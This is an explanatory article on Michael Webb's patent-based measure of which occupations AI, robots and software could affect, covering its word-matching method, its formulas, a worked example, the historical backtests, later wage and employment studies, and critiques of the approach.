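# Michael Webb's patent-based measure of which jobs AI could affect

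## How does the method turn patents and job descriptions into an exposure score?

Michael Webb's exposure measure estimates which occupations a technology could affect by counting how often similar phrases appear in the technology's patents and in official job descriptions. Webb (2019) proposed it in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* and applied it to industrial robots, software and artificial intelligence (AI). An occupation's exposure score measures how much a technology's patents bear on the tasks people do in that occupation. It does not measure whether those workers will end up better or worse off.

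The drafts of Webb's working paper differ enough that any figure from it needs a date. In the first, dated 15 May 2019, Webb builds the measure and sets out the whole algorithm, but declines to predict job losses. A longer draft, dated 6 November 2019, was posted on the working-paper site SSRN on 15 November, and Webb last revised it there on 11 January 2020. In its abstract, he goes further and sets out "to predict the impacts of a technology on occupations", drawing on the history of robots and software.

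### Why patents

Few firms had adopted AI in the 2010s, so economists could not relate its adoption to changes in employment, as they had with robots. They relied instead on case studies and expert judgement. The standard example of expert judgement is *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford academics Frey and Osborne. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the descriptions of 70 occupations and marked each one 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, and 0 if not. They marked only the occupations they felt surest about. A statistical classifier then learned how the marks related to nine ratings of each occupation, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used this to give all 702 occupations in the data a probability of automation. All of these probabilities therefore depended on the 70 initial judgements.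 Frey and Osborne acknowledged that subjective judgements are "often not replicable" and can lead a researcher to rig the data without noticing.

AI made the problem worse because the technology was changing quickly and even specialists did not agree on which tasks it did well. Muro, Whiton and Maxim (2019), in *What Jobs Are Affected by AI?*, a Brookings Institution report that used Webb's scores, also point out that earlier forecasts had mostly lumped robots, software and AI together as "automation". Webb wanted a source that he could use in the same way for any technology, including past ones whose effects on jobs were already on record.

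Webb took his job descriptions from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The department compiles it from continuing surveys of workers, and occupation experts fill some gaps. O\*NET lists each occupation's tasks in ordinary English, which gave Webb the free text he needed. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), a recent paper on exposure measures, counts 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation–task pairs in release 30.2, or about twenty tasks per occupation.

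Webb used patents to represent the technology. Muro and colleagues defend this choice by noting that applicants pay a nontrivial fee, so a filing is some evidence that somebody expects the invention to sell. A companion Brookings commentary, *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*, adds that patents probably predict better than experts do, but it offers no test of this.

### From patents to phrases

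No patent-office category corresponds to AI, to software or to robots, so Webb picked out patents by searching their titles and abstracts for keywords. He took the records from Google's patent database and kept one document per patent family (the set of filings that cover a single invention), the earliest filed. For software he followed an existing study's choice of words. For AI and robots he chose the words by hand. These were the rules and the yields in the May 2019 draft:

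| Technology | Title or abstract must include | Patents | Verb–noun pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | "neural network", "deep learning", "reinforcement learning", "supervised learning", "unsupervised learning" or "generative model" | 16,485 | 8,264 |
| Software | "software", "computer" or "program", and none of "chip", "semiconductor", "bus", "circuit" or "circuitry" | 1,371,026 | 711,214 |
| Robots | "robot" | 114,496 | 54,238 |

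The AI list is narrow and includes neither "artificial intelligence" nor "machine learning". This is at least partly deliberate, because Webb uses "artificial intelligence" to mean machine-learning algorithms, mainly those for supervised and reinforcement learning. Supervised learning infers a rule from examples with known answers, and reinforcement learning improves by trial and error. He uses "software" to mean programs in which a person has written out the steps. The distinction matters to him because economists already had a theory that software takes over "routine" tasks, which a programmer can reduce to instructions, and he expected learning algorithms to be able to do some of the others.

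The same draft discusses what makes a task suitable for machine learning: whether data exist, whether anyone can measure success, and whether the algorithm can act on the world. Webb calculates the score from the text of patents and job descriptions alone, without using these criteria, so he can later compare it with the theory.

After selecting the AI patents, Webb uses only their titles. A title tends to state an invention's main application ("Method for diagnosing diseases"), whereas the abstract, description and claims are full of technical detail about how the invention works, which would obscure the application. A patent can therefore be selected because of its abstract, but only the nine or ten words of its title contribute to the score.

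Webb next reduces each title to verb–noun pairs, which he calls "capability pairs". A dependency parser, a program that works out the grammatical relations between words in a sentence, finds each verb and its direct object. It scores 91.85% on the standard test for such programs. Webb then reduces the words to their dictionary forms, so "predicting" and "predicted" both become "predict", and drops verbs such as "use" and "have", which express no particular capability. "Method for diagnosing diseases" becomes (diagnose, disease), and "Adaptive system and method for predicting response times in a service environment" becomes (predict, time).

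Many titles yield no verb-object pairs. The 16,485 AI patents gave 8,264 pairs, about one for every two titles, and the rate is similar for software and robots. For example, "Methods and apparatus for reinforcement learning" has no verb with an object. A patent on a system for identifying butterfly species produced only (have, function) and (use, same), both of which Webb discards. A reader can tell what that invention does, but the parser misses it because the title uses "identification" instead of "identify".

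The verbs and objects that remain after filtering seem sensible. The most common verbs in AI patent titles include "recognize", "predict", "detect", "identify" and "classify", with objects such as speech, fraud, prognosis and cancer. Software patent titles often describe recording, storing and reproducing data, while robot patent titles often describe cleaning, welding, moving and carrying.

### From phrases to a score

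The parser also extracts verb-noun pairs from the job tasks in O\*NET. For example, it extracts (interpret, test) and (diagnose, condition) from a doctor's task, "Interpret tests to diagnose patient's condition". Most occupations have between 20 and 40 pairs, and 92% have more than 15.

Exact matches between the two lists would be rare, because job descriptions use general nouns and patents often use specific ones. If a task mentions animals and a patent mentions mammals, the two should count as similar, but a thesaurus would not match them because the words are not synonyms. Webb therefore groups the nouns with WordNet, a Princeton University database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy of concepts. For instance, "economist" falls under "social scientist", then "scientist", "person", "causal agent", "physical entity" and finally "entity". If he groups at the level that contains "person",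 (recognize, economist) becomes (recognize, person). He does not group the verbs, which must match exactly.

Webb had to choose how specific the word categories should be. Broad categories put unlike things together, while narrow ones leave out more general words. Grouping at the level of "dog", for example, excludes "mammal" and "animal". At level 5 (higher numbers are more specific), more than a quarter of the O\*NET pairs would drop out for this reason. Webb chose level 3 and reran the analysis at levels 2, 4 and 5. The broad patterns held, but level 2 noticeably changed the relation between software exposure and wages, and level 5 somewhat flattened the relation between AI exposure and wages.

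Now the arithmetic. Each combination of a verb and a noun category gets a score equal to its share of all such combinations in the technology's patent titles:

$$rf_c^t = \frac{f_c^t}{\sum_{c' \in C^t} f_{c'}^t}$$

Here $t$ is the technology, $c$ is one combination of verb and noun category, $f_c^t$ is the number of times $c$ occurs in the titles of technology $t$'s patents, and $C^t$ is the set of all combinations found in those titles. The denominator adds up the counts for every combination $c'$ in that set. If phrases like "diagnose condition" make up 0.1% of the AI total, every task phrase of that kind scores 0.001.

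An occupation's exposure score is a weighted average of the scores of its own phrases:

$$\text{Exposure}_{i,t} = \frac{\sum_{k \in K_i} \left[ w_{k,i} \cdot \sum_{c \in S_k} rf_c^t \right]}{\sum_{k \in K_i} \left[ w_{k,i} \cdot |S_k| \right]}$$

$K_i$ is the set of tasks in occupation $i$. For each task $k$, $S_k$ is the set of phrases that the parser extracted, $|S_k|$ is the number of those phrases, and $w_{k,i}$ is the task's weight in the occupation. The numerator adds up the phrase scores within each task, multiplies each sum by the task's weight, and totals the results. The denominator is the number of phrases, weighted the same way.

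The weights come from O\*NET's surveys, in which workers report how often they do a task, how important it is and whether it is relevant to their job. Webb averages the three ratings and rescales the results so that an occupation's weights sum to one. For example, in O\*NET's *Task Ratings* for release 22.0, a version that Webb cites, about 97% of 67 workers called one production occupation's task relevant, 60 workers rated its importance at 4.65 on average, and 53% of 59 workers put it in the highest of seven frequency categories. Webb does not explain in the May draft how he converts the percentage, the importance rating and the frequency categories to a common scale before averaging them.

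### A worked example

Webb illustrates the calculation with precision agriculture technicians, who use sensors and mapping data to help farms decide where to sample, spray and fertilise. O\*NET lists 22 tasks for them, and the May 2019 draft shows six of them, with phrase scores multiplied by 100 to give percentages. The last two columns apply the formula.

| Task (shortened) | Weight | Phrases and scores (×100) | Weight × sum of scores | Weight × number of phrases |
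|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop soil sampling grids, identify sites, test soil characteristics | 0.050 | develop grid 0.050; identify site 0.234; test characteristic 0.084 | 0.0184 | 0.150 |
| Document and maintain records | 0.049 | maintain record 0.000 | 0.0000 | 0.049 |
| Analyse geospatial data to determine agricultural implications | 0.048 | analyze datum 0.469; determine implication 0.837 | 0.0627 | 0.096 |
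| Apply information to reduce environmental impacts | 0.048 | apply information 0.000; reduce impact 0.151 | 0.0072 | 0.096 |
| Install, calibrate or maintain sensors and controls | 0.045 | maintain sensor 0.000 | 0.0000 | 0.045 |
| Identify areas that need pesticide by analysing data on insect movement | 0.038 | identify area 0.234; analyze datum 0.469; determine movement 0.502 | 0.0458 | 0.114 |
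| Total | 0.278 | 12 phrases | 0.134 | 0.550 |

Dividing 0.134 by 0.550 gives about 0.244 on the ×100 scale, or 0.00244 as a plain fraction. These six tasks carry only 28% of the total weight, and the occupation's real score uses all 22. The real score is probably lower, since the axis in Webb's plot of all occupations' scores is marked only up to 0.002.

In the example, "identify site" and "identify area" have the same score, presumably because the WordNet grouping puts both nouns in one category. "Determine implication" and "determine movement" have different scores, so their nouns must belong to different categories.

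The survey weights hardly affect the score in this example because they are close to equal, and a plain average of the twelve phrases would be 0.253. The number of phrases in each task matters more. The formula averages over phrases, so a task that yields three phrases counts three times as much as a task that yields one. Averaging within each task first, then across tasks, would lower the score to 0.203. A job's score can therefore depend on how wordy its description is and how the words are spread across tasks.

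Judging by the printed percentages, each phrase's AI score also rests on few patents. All seven of the different non-zero scores fit whole-number counts out of a total of roughly 5,970 pairs. That total is presumably lower than 8,264 because the method discards verbs like "use" and nouns too general for the chosen WordNet level. If the total is right, "determine implication" occurs 50 times in AI patent titles, "analyze datum" 28 times and "develop grid" three times. One more patent title containing "develop grid" would raise that phrase's score by a third. Averaging over 20 to 40 phrases reduces this sensitivity somewhat, but the AI scores still rest on much less evidence than the software scores, which draw on 86 times as many pairs.

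A score of zero also needs careful interpretation. To save computing time, Webb keeps only the most common combinations, which together account for 80% of all occurrences. This leaves about 1,000 distinct combinations for AI and about 3,000 for software. "Maintain sensor" may score zero because no AI patent title contains anything like it, or because similar combinations were too rare to make the cutoff. Moving the cutoff to 70% or 90% left his results essentially unchanged.

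Because relative frequency gives a lot of weight to a few very common phrases, Webb also tried scoring each combination by its inverse rank (1 for the most frequent, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third). The AI results were essentially identical. The pattern for software weakened, and the line for robots fell slightly more steeply across the lower half of the wage distribution. These checks show that the AI scores do not depend on one arbitrary setting, but because every version uses the same patents and task descriptions, they do not test whether the scores predict anything.

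### How to read the number

The agriculture technicians' score of 0.244 means that a typical phrase from those six tasks resembles about one in 410 of the phrases in AI patent titles. It does not measure the share of their work that AI could do, though it is easy to misread that way. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) still includes Webb's measure among the ones it compares, and a table there describes the score as the percentage of "AI-patent noun-verb pairs in the job's tasks", which a reader could take for a fraction of the working day.

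Because the score is a share, it also doesn't depend on the total number of patents. If the number of AI patents doubled but their mix of subjects stayed the same, no occupation's exposure would change. The score therefore reflects the uses inventors are developing a technology for, but not how fast the technology is coming.

For these reasons, researchers rarely publish the raw scores. The May draft and Muro and colleagues both express them as the number of standard deviations above or below the average occupation. Scores can also be given as exposure percentiles, which rank occupations from 0 to 100, weighted by employment. Ranking is the sensible use of the measure because almost every occupation has some match. Muro and colleagues report that 740 of the 769 occupations in their data shared at least one phrase with AI patents.

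### What the score leaves out

The first omission Webb lists is adoption. A patent shows that somebody thinks an invention could do a task, but employers may adopt it late or never, so he calls the measure a leading indicator of technological change. Most exposure measures have this gap. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the field, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) complain that such measures assess whether automation is feasible but ignore the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine how likely it is and how soon it comes.

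The score also misses indirect effects. The car ruined the horse breeders' trade without automating any part of horse breeding, so comparing car patents with a breeder's task list would not have revealed the threat. Redesigning a workplace can have the same result. A railway can replace ticket inspectors with station barriers rather than robots that walk through the carriages, and a patent on a barrier need not mention anything an inspector does.

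The method also misses new work, because O\*NET describes only jobs that already exist. It would not capture new jobs like those the car created for mechanics and roadside restaurant workers, or a task such as labelling billions of photographs a day, which nobody would have paid people to do. Webb suggests that one could look for new work by searching patents for capabilities that match no current occupation.

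Finally, matching phrases cannot show whether a technology will substitute for workers, by doing a task in their place, or augment them, by making them more productive at it. Astronomers score high on AI exposure, but Webb thinks they are more likely to use AI as a tool than to be replaced by it. An algorithm that diagnoses disease might displace doctors, help them diagnose better or push them into other specialities. Webb left the question open in May 2019. By November, he had estimated what had happened to employment and wages in the occupations most exposed to robots and to software, and he assumed that AI would follow the same long-run pattern of substitution.

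## What did the method predict, and have wages and employment followed?

Webb's May 2019 draft plots occupations' average exposure to robots, software and AI against their average wage. Robot exposure is highest in low-wage occupations and software exposure in middle-wage ones, while AI exposure peaks around the 90th wage percentile. Highly educated workers are also more exposed to AI than other workers, and less exposed to robots and software.

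The occupations with high AI scores in that draft include power plant operators, power dispatchers, logistics managers, chemical engineers, fraud and credit analysts, political scientists and astronomers. Those with low scores include baristas, fitness trainers, flight attendants and home health aides, but also chief executives and university professors, so high pay does not guarantee a high score. Utilities score highest among industries, followed by agriculture, extraction and construction, and then manufacturing. Many jobs in these industries involve inspecting things or controlling industrial systems, which much of the AI patented by 2017 also did.

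Webb also compared the scores with five standard ratings of how routine an occupation's work is. AI exposure rose steeply with non-routine analytical work, while software exposure rose much less. Work that depends on personal relationships had little connection with exposure to any of the three technologies. The five ratings together explain only about 15% of the variation in AI scores, so saying that AI does analytical work summarizes the ranking only loosely.

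Average AI exposure rises through workers' twenties and thirties and peaks around age 40, partly because many exposed occupations require long training or experience. Exposure to robots and software falls until about 35 and then levels off. At every age, men's occupations are more exposed than women's to all three technologies.

The May draft checks the AI scores against a detailed manual study of lawyers, which rated the likely impact of automation on each kind of legal work. Webb counted a score of zero as "light" impact and anything higher as "moderate", and his method agreed with the study on seven of eight categories, or 95.4% when weighted by hours billed. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a method that gave every task a zero would have matched the six categories that the study rated "light", which made up 64% of the hours. The comparison also left out document review,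 the only category for which the study predicted a strong impact.

### Why a high score could mean more work or less

In the later draft, Webb treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks, some of which a machine can take over. Automating a task reduces the labour needed for each unit of output, so employment would fall if output stayed the same. But automation also makes output cheaper, so customers may buy more of it, which raises demand for people to do the remaining tasks. The net effect on employment depends on how strongly demand responds to the lower price, how many tasks the machine takes over, and how well the remaining tasks fit together as a job.

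Bank tellers are the usual example of a job where automation need not reduce employment. Cash machines took over much of the work of handing out money, so each branch needed fewer tellers. They also made branches cheaper to run, so banks could open more of them, and the remaining tellers spent more of their time dealing with customers. Suppose cash machines cut the number of tellers needed per branch by 30%. Total teller employment would then fall if the number of branches grew by less than about 43% and rise if it grew by more, though the tellers' exposure score would be the same in both cases.

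Determining the direction of the effect therefore requires evidence about what happened to exposed workers. Almost no such evidence existed for AI in 2019, so Webb turned to the two older technologies.

### The backtest on robots and software

Webb used US census samples from 1980 to 2010 and divided workers into cells by occupation and industry, such as welders in car manufacturing. He then tested whether wages or employment had fallen in cells with more exposed occupations, relative to other cells. He included industry fixed effects, which allow each industry its own average change, so that he compared occupations within the same industry and did not mistake an industry-wide decline for an effect of automation. He also controlled for other characteristics of the occupations, and he ran the robot analysis only in manufacturing, where firms used industrial robots.

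*How Are Patented AI, Software and Robot Technologies Related to Wage Changes* (Fossen, Samaan and Sorgner, 2022), which reuses Webb's scores, summarises the results as ranges. They compare an occupation at the 75th exposure percentile with one at the 25th. The last column converts the wage figures into a change per percentile, which is needed for the AI projection.

| Technology | Wages | Share of industry employment | Implied wage change per percentile |
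|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 8–14% lower | 9–18% lower | −0.0016 to −0.0028 |
| Software | 2–6% lower | 7–11% lower | −0.0004 to −0.0012 |

These are relative changes over three decades. An exposed occupation could have lost 10% against its neighbours while its workers' pay still rose.

Substitution is the better guess for robots and software, since more exposed occupations did worse on both wages and employment, but the results do not establish that the technology was the cause. Occupations more exposed to robots may have had other problems that the controls missed, such as import competition that hurt production workers more than managers in the same industry. The regressions also explain only a small part of the variation between cells. The average effect could still be real, but the exposure score is a weak guide to any single occupation.

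The backtest also can't be treated as a forecast because it relies on data that nobody had in 1980. The patents in the May draft come from an October 2017 snapshot of Google's database, with no filter by date, and the task descriptions come from the version of O\*NET current when Webb wrote. Fossen and colleagues confirm that the 2020 draft doesn't restrict patents by date either. They add that few of the patents predate the 1990s and that most are from this century.

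The scores that "predict" wage changes from 1980 therefore rest largely on later inventions, matched to jobs as they stood at the end of the period. This could bias the result either way. If software had removed a task from an occupation by 2010, the task may no longer appear in the occupation's description, making the occupation look less exposed than it was. But inventors may also have aimed their patents at work already in decline, which would make the scores look more predictive than they were. The backtest shows that, given patents from the whole period, the measure picks out the occupations that lost ground. It does not show how well early patents alone would have picked them out, which is what matters for AI.

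### From robots and software to AI

Webb projects the effects of AI by assuming that exposure to it will have the same negative relationship with wages that exposure to robots or software had. He applies the coefficient for either robots or software to each occupation's AI exposure percentile, then recalculates the wage distribution.

Applying the robot coefficient of 0.0028 per percentile to two occupations 80 percentiles apart in AI exposure, say at the 10th and the 90th, gives a gap in log wages of 80 × 0.0028 = 0.224. Because $e^{-0.224}$ is about 0.80, wages in the more exposed occupation would end up about 20% lower, relative to the other occupation's, than they otherwise would have been. Over three decades, that is about 0.7 percentage points slower growth a year.

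The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of coefficient. The figure of 0.0028 is the top of the robot range in the table. The bottom of that range would make the gap 12%, and the software range would make it 3% to 9%. Webb had no evidence on which of the older technologies AI would resemble.

Across the whole workforce, Webb projects that the 90:10 ratio, the wage at the 90th percentile divided by the wage at the 10th, would be 4% lower with the software coefficient and 9% lower with the robot coefficient. Inequality falls on this measure because workers near the 90th percentile are the most exposed. The effect is smaller than in the two-occupation example because the average exposure gap between high and low earners is much less than 80 percentiles; the 9% figure implies a gap of about 34 percentiles. The 99:90 ratio rises because exposure is lower among the very highest earners,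 who include chief executives.

Webb declined to make any such prediction in the May draft, and the history he added later covers only robots and software. The projection is therefore best read as an estimate of who would lose, and roughly how much, if AI substitutes for workers as robots or software did.

### What happened in AI-exposed occupations

Muro and colleagues sorted American jobs by exposure in their Brookings report but did not look at outcomes. The news site CityLab, in a summary reposted in ArtsJournal's *New Study*, put just under 18% of US jobs, about 25 million, in the high-exposure group and called them "threatened", but an exposure score cannot show that a job is threatened. Brookings's commentary lists financial managers, programmers, market research specialists and management analysts among those most affected.

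Fossen and colleagues tested the projection against wages. They used the Current Population Survey, in which the US Census Bureau interviews many of the same people a year apart, to calculate how each worker's hourly pay had changed. They related that change to all three of Webb's scores at once, controlling for starting pay, education, age, industry and other characteristics. The main sample has 58,394 observations from 2016 to 2021.

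Workers in occupations one standard deviation more exposed to AI had annual wage growth 2.68 percentage points higher. The same difference in exposure was associated with growth 3.26 points lower for software and 2.46 points lower for robots. The software and robot results match Webb's backtest, but the AI result contradicts his projection, so Fossen and colleagues call his assumption that AI would follow the same pattern "questionable". Leaving out the pandemic years hardly changed the results.

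There are good reasons to discount the size of these numbers. The 2.68 points apply only to people who stayed in the same occupation. The survey records 58% of workers as changing occupation from one year to the next, far more than really do, so many of these changes are presumably the same job coded differently. For workers recorded as switching, the AI estimate is about one point lower growth. Across all workers, the AI gain averages about half a point a year.

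The estimate may also partly reflect high pay rather than growing pay. In the same table, men's wages grow 14.6 points a year faster than women's, and college graduates' wages grow almost 30 points faster than those of people who did not finish high school. Gaps this large would soon produce absurd differences in pay. They probably arise because the regression holds starting pay fixed and the survey measures it with a lot of error. A graduate recorded at an unusually low wage one year will tend to return to a typical graduate's wage the next, which counts as growth. AI-exposed occupations pay well, so some of their apparent wage growth may have the same origin. Consistent with this, the AI estimate falls from 8.0 points to 2.7 as Fossen and colleagues add controls for industry and occupation, including the occupation's average wage. The raw correlation between AI exposure and wage growth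 is slightly negative and close to zero.

The German evidence uses better wage data. In *High-skilled Human Workers in Non-Routine Jobs are Susceptible to AI Automation*, Özgul, Fregin and colleagues (2024) matched Webb's American scores to German occupations and used social security records for about 3 million workers from 2012 to 2019. One standard deviation more AI exposure was associated with 2.3 percentage points more wage growth over the seven years, or about a third of a point a year, so the result isn't directly comparable with the similar American figure. The estimate barely changed when they added controls for the worker, the firm and the broad occupation.

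If AI had followed the same pattern as robots at an even pace, the same difference in exposure would have been associated with wages about two points lower after seven years.

The wage gains in Germany were largest in jobs made up mainly of routine mental work, at 2.7 points, compared with 1.5 in analytical jobs. Özgul and colleagues also checked whether AI might be raising average pay by pushing out the weakest performers. Exposed workers were slightly more likely to become unemployed or move to marginal jobs, but with full controls the difference was less than 0.01 percentage points, far too small to explain the wage result. They take the pattern as a sign that AI was making workers more productive. That explanation requires exposed workers to have been using AI, and the records do not show that they were.

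Employment results are similar in the rest of Europe. Albanesi, Dias da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *New technologies and jobs in Europe*, studied 16 countries from 2011 to 2019, using Webb's scores alongside another American measure. On average, the more exposed occupations increased their share of employment, especially those with more young and skilled workers. Only a few countries showed a decline. The 2023 version of the paper found little relationship between exposure and wages, so the wage gains in the American and German studies do not hold everywhere. AI may have had little to do with the employment growth, because the occupations that grew were often skilled ones and demand for educated workers could have risen for other reasons.

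### Is it too early to tell?

Webb's projection covers decades, so these studies, which each cover five to ten years and stop in 2019 or 2021, may be too short and too early to test it. Few firms were using AI then. *AI in Demand* (Storm, Gonschor and Schmidt, 2025) cites figures showing that the share of German firms using AI rose from 6% in 2019 to 13% in 2023. Fossen and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship could change direction once firms use the patented technology more fully, and that they have not shown cause and effect.

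This defence is reasonable, because if hardly anyone in an exposed occupation was working with AI, we could not learn much from its wages about AI's effect on pay. The same point weakens the optimistic reading, since AI cannot have raised pay much in firms that had not adopted it. Özgul and colleagues suggest treating their estimates as lower bounds because adoption was only beginning. That follows only if later effects go in the same direction as the early ones, and they may not, because a tool can make people more productive at first and replace them when it improves.

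There is also no firm evidence that the link between AI exposure and wage growth has strengthened over time. Fossen and colleagues report that it rose from 1.66 points in 2011–2015 to 2.68 in 2016–2021, and suggest that spreading adoption may be the reason, but the margins of error are wide enough for the difference to be chance.

Storm and colleagues avoid part of the problem by measuring demand for AI skills in German job advertisements from 2017 to 2023 instead of using patents. Their study therefore tests AI's early effects, not Webb's scores. They compared workers as demand changed in their occupation and area, and used national trends to filter out local causes. They found no meaningful effect on the average worker's earnings or employment. When the share of advertisements asking for AI skills doubled, experts earned about 0.65% more, while less skilled groups lost up to 0.3%.

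In their data, the gap between high and low earners has so far widened with AI demand, whereas Webb projected that it would narrow. The same doubling was associated with 3.9% lower earnings and eight fewer days of work a year for the lowest-paid tenth of workers, while higher-paid groups gained up to 2.5%. Storm and colleagues call these estimates suggestive, and the period is short.

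## What do patents and matched phrases miss about AI?

The early wage results may mean that AI is not affecting jobs the way robots and software did, or that the scores pick out the wrong occupations. Wrong scores would undermine the projection however the wage evidence turns out, so it matters how well they identify the jobs that AI can affect.

### When the matching goes wrong

Webb's method reduces a task to a verb and a noun, dropping the words that specify what the noun refers to. Elevator installers score high on exposure to robots because "elevator cars" becomes "cars", and robots handle many vehicles in factories, though they rarely install elevators. Meindl, Frank and Mendonça (2021), in *Exposure of occupations to technologies of the fourth industrial revolution*, give the example of diagnosing a patient's condition and diagnosing a machine's condition. Both become "diagnose condition",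 so a patent on engine faults can raise a doctor's score.

The same problem may have raised the score of precision agriculture technicians. Their highest-scoring phrase is "determine implication". Webb's examples of what AI patents "determine" include similarity, relevance, strategy and risk, so few of the patents behind that score are likely to have much to do with soil.

*The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2023) lists tasks that Webb's word-matching method scores at zero even though relevant patents exist, and others that it matches to the wrong patents.

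Webb replies that averages over groups of occupations are more reliable than the score of any one. That is right if the errors are independent, since averaging over 100 occupations would then shrink the typical error to a tenth of its size. But averaging doesn't remove errors that tend in the same direction. Official descriptions of professional jobs may use more phrases like "analyse data" and "determine implications", which match AI patents on almost any subject. That would inflate AI scores across the upper part of the wage distribution, where Webb finds the most exposure.

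Webb's 95.4% agreement with the manual study of lawyers offers only limited reassurance about individual tasks. The check sorted tasks only into zero and non-zero, so it didn't test whether the non-zero scores were the right size, and an occupation's rank depends on their size. It also covered only one occupation, and he advises readers to be careful with results for single occupations.

Newer methods replace word matching with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A computer can use them to calculate how similar two texts are even if they share no words. Septiandri and colleagues embed each task description and the full title and abstract of 24,758 AI patents filed in the United States from 2015 to 2022. They find the most similar patent for each task and count the task as affected if the similarity is above the 90th percentile. An occupation's score is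 the share of its tasks that are affected. Because the cut-off is a percentile, this measure, like Webb's, is better at ranking occupations than at estimating how much of their work AI could do.

Embeddings make mistakes too. Septiandri and colleagues count changing the programs of computer-controlled machine tools as an affected task, but its closest patent concerns "configuration changes of a network element in a blockchain ledger". Both texts are about changing settings on a machine, but the patented technology doesn't do a machinist's work.

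Septiandri and colleagues also repeated Webb's historical analysis with their own scores and found that exposure to robots was associated with 4% lower wages and exposure to software with 7% lower wages. They argue that spurious keyword matches lead Webb's method to overstate the effects. Their robot estimate fits this argument because it is below Webb's range of 8–14%, but their software estimate is above his range of 2–6%.

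Their results still support Webb's broad picture. The highest scores are in jobs that need a community college or bachelor's degree, and the lowest are in jobs that need a high school diploma or less. Power dispatchers rank near the top in both studies. If the white-collar pattern came only from vague verbs and nouns, it should have weakened when the method used whole abstracts.

### What inventors had not patented

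Firms keep some inventions secret and publish others as research papers or open-source code, so patents cover only part of what AI can do. Septiandri and colleagues suggest adding papers and code repositories to the data. This would improve coverage but give up one advantage of patents, whose titles and abstracts often describe what an invention is for.

The number of patents is also a poor guide to how much a technology affects work. *Technology and Labor Markets* (Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2025) found that between 1920 and 1980 chemicals and electronics produced many patents that resembled few workers' tasks, while mechanisation affected tasks far more than its share of patents would suggest. Webb's score avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on the total number of patents.

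Patent data is also delayed, because patent offices generally publish applications 18 months after filing. Most of the applications in Webb's October 2017 snapshot therefore date from before mid-2016. Databases can add further delay. Meindl and colleagues had patents filed up to 2020, but so many recent ones were missing that they considered their analysis most useful for 1970 to 2015.

Webb's patents predate large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The eight most common verbs in his AI patent titles include "generate", and his examples of what the patents generate are images, ratings, lexicons, warnings, descriptions and recommendations. The eight don't include "write" or "translate", although Webb names translation as a task that suits machine learning. He also expected an algorithm that answers customers' questions to need new training data whenever the company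 released a product, but a language model can often answer from the new manual without more training.

More recent patents would fix some of this. In a 2024 report, the World Intellectual Property Organization counted about 54,000 generative AI inventions published from 2014 to 2023, more than a quarter of them in 2023. Inventors do patent generative AI, so a newer set of patents would include a great deal that Webb's could not.

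But newer patents may not be enough. Septiandri and colleagues used patents filed as late as 2022, and proofreaders still ranked among their 20 least affected occupations, even though language models proofread well. This is probably because nobody needs to invent a proofreading machine when a general-purpose model can already proofread. A patent on a better way to train language models might yield the phrase "train model", which resembles the work of a machine-learning engineer but not that of a proofreader, translator or copywriter.

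Patents worked better for robots because a welding robot's patent usually mentions welding. They probably still work for AI built into a scanner or a power grid. But the more firms rely on one general model for many jobs, the less useful its patents are for identifying those jobs.

Meindl and colleagues find that the technologies they study may reduce job growth, and that the effect appears 10 to 20 years after a patent is filed. On that timetable, even patents from 2016 would be a reasonable guide to the late 2020s and early 2030s. But language models went from research to everyday office work much faster.

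### Replaced or helped?

Even a correct match between a patent and a task doesn't show whether the worker gains or loses. To distinguish the two, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, in *Technology and Labor Displacement* (2023), divide tasks into routine and non-routine before comparing them with patents. They count technology that resembles routine tasks as labour-saving, since a machine can follow the same steps as the worker, and technology that resembles non-routine tasks as labour-augmenting, since it is more likely to help a person who must still exercise judgement.

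This rule is sensible for conventional software but much less reliable for AI, which is attractive mainly because it can do work nobody has managed to write down as steps. Applying the rule to Webb's AI patents would label much of the technology as helpful to workers simply because the tasks are non-routine.

Septiandri and colleagues borrow another approach. It measures automation by comparing patents with tasks, and augmentation by comparing patents with detailed job titles from the census. Hearing aid specialists gain by this test, partly because no patent matches their task of counselling patients and families. The case of the proofreaders is a reason to be wary of that inference, since AI may be able to do a task that no patent matches.

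Schmidt and colleagues offer a more useful answer, which is that the effect depends on how exposure is spread across a job. Automatic telephone exchanges took over nearly everything operators did, and demand for operators collapsed. A tool that fills in expense reports for academic economists leaves them more time for research. To capture the difference, the study first gives each task $j$ an exposure equal to the share of a period's patents that closely resemble it. For an occupation with $n$ tasks, it then calculates two numbers:

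$$\text{Mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \text{Exposure}_j \qquad \text{Concentration} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (\text{Exposure}_j - \text{Mean})^2$$

Two occupations might each have four tasks. In the first, every task resembles 5% of patents. In the second, one task resembles 20% and the rest resemble none. The mean is 0.05 in both, but concentration is zero in the first and 0.0075 in the second. Webb's average would not distinguish between them. The model predicts that the second occupation will do better because its workers can move their time to the other three tasks.

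The study tests this on almost two centuries of American data. One language model summarised each patent, and another with web search listed about fourteen tasks for each census occupation in every decade from 1850 to 2010. The economists then compared embeddings of each decade's tasks with embeddings of patent summaries from the same period, which avoids the mismatch of dates in Webb's backtest.

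Occupations with mean exposure one standard deviation higher had employment growth 11 to 13 percentage points lower, on average, over the following decade. Among occupations with the same mean exposure, growth was 6 or 7 points higher for each additional standard deviation of concentration. But occupations' growth rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 75 points per decade, and the ten-year regressions explain less than 5% of the variation within decades. The estimates for 1880 to 1920 were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

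Inventors may have targeted occupations that were already in trouble, so Schmidt and colleagues also predicted each field's patents from earlier breakthroughs in other fields. The results were similar, which makes a causal interpretation more plausible for their study than for Webb's comparison.

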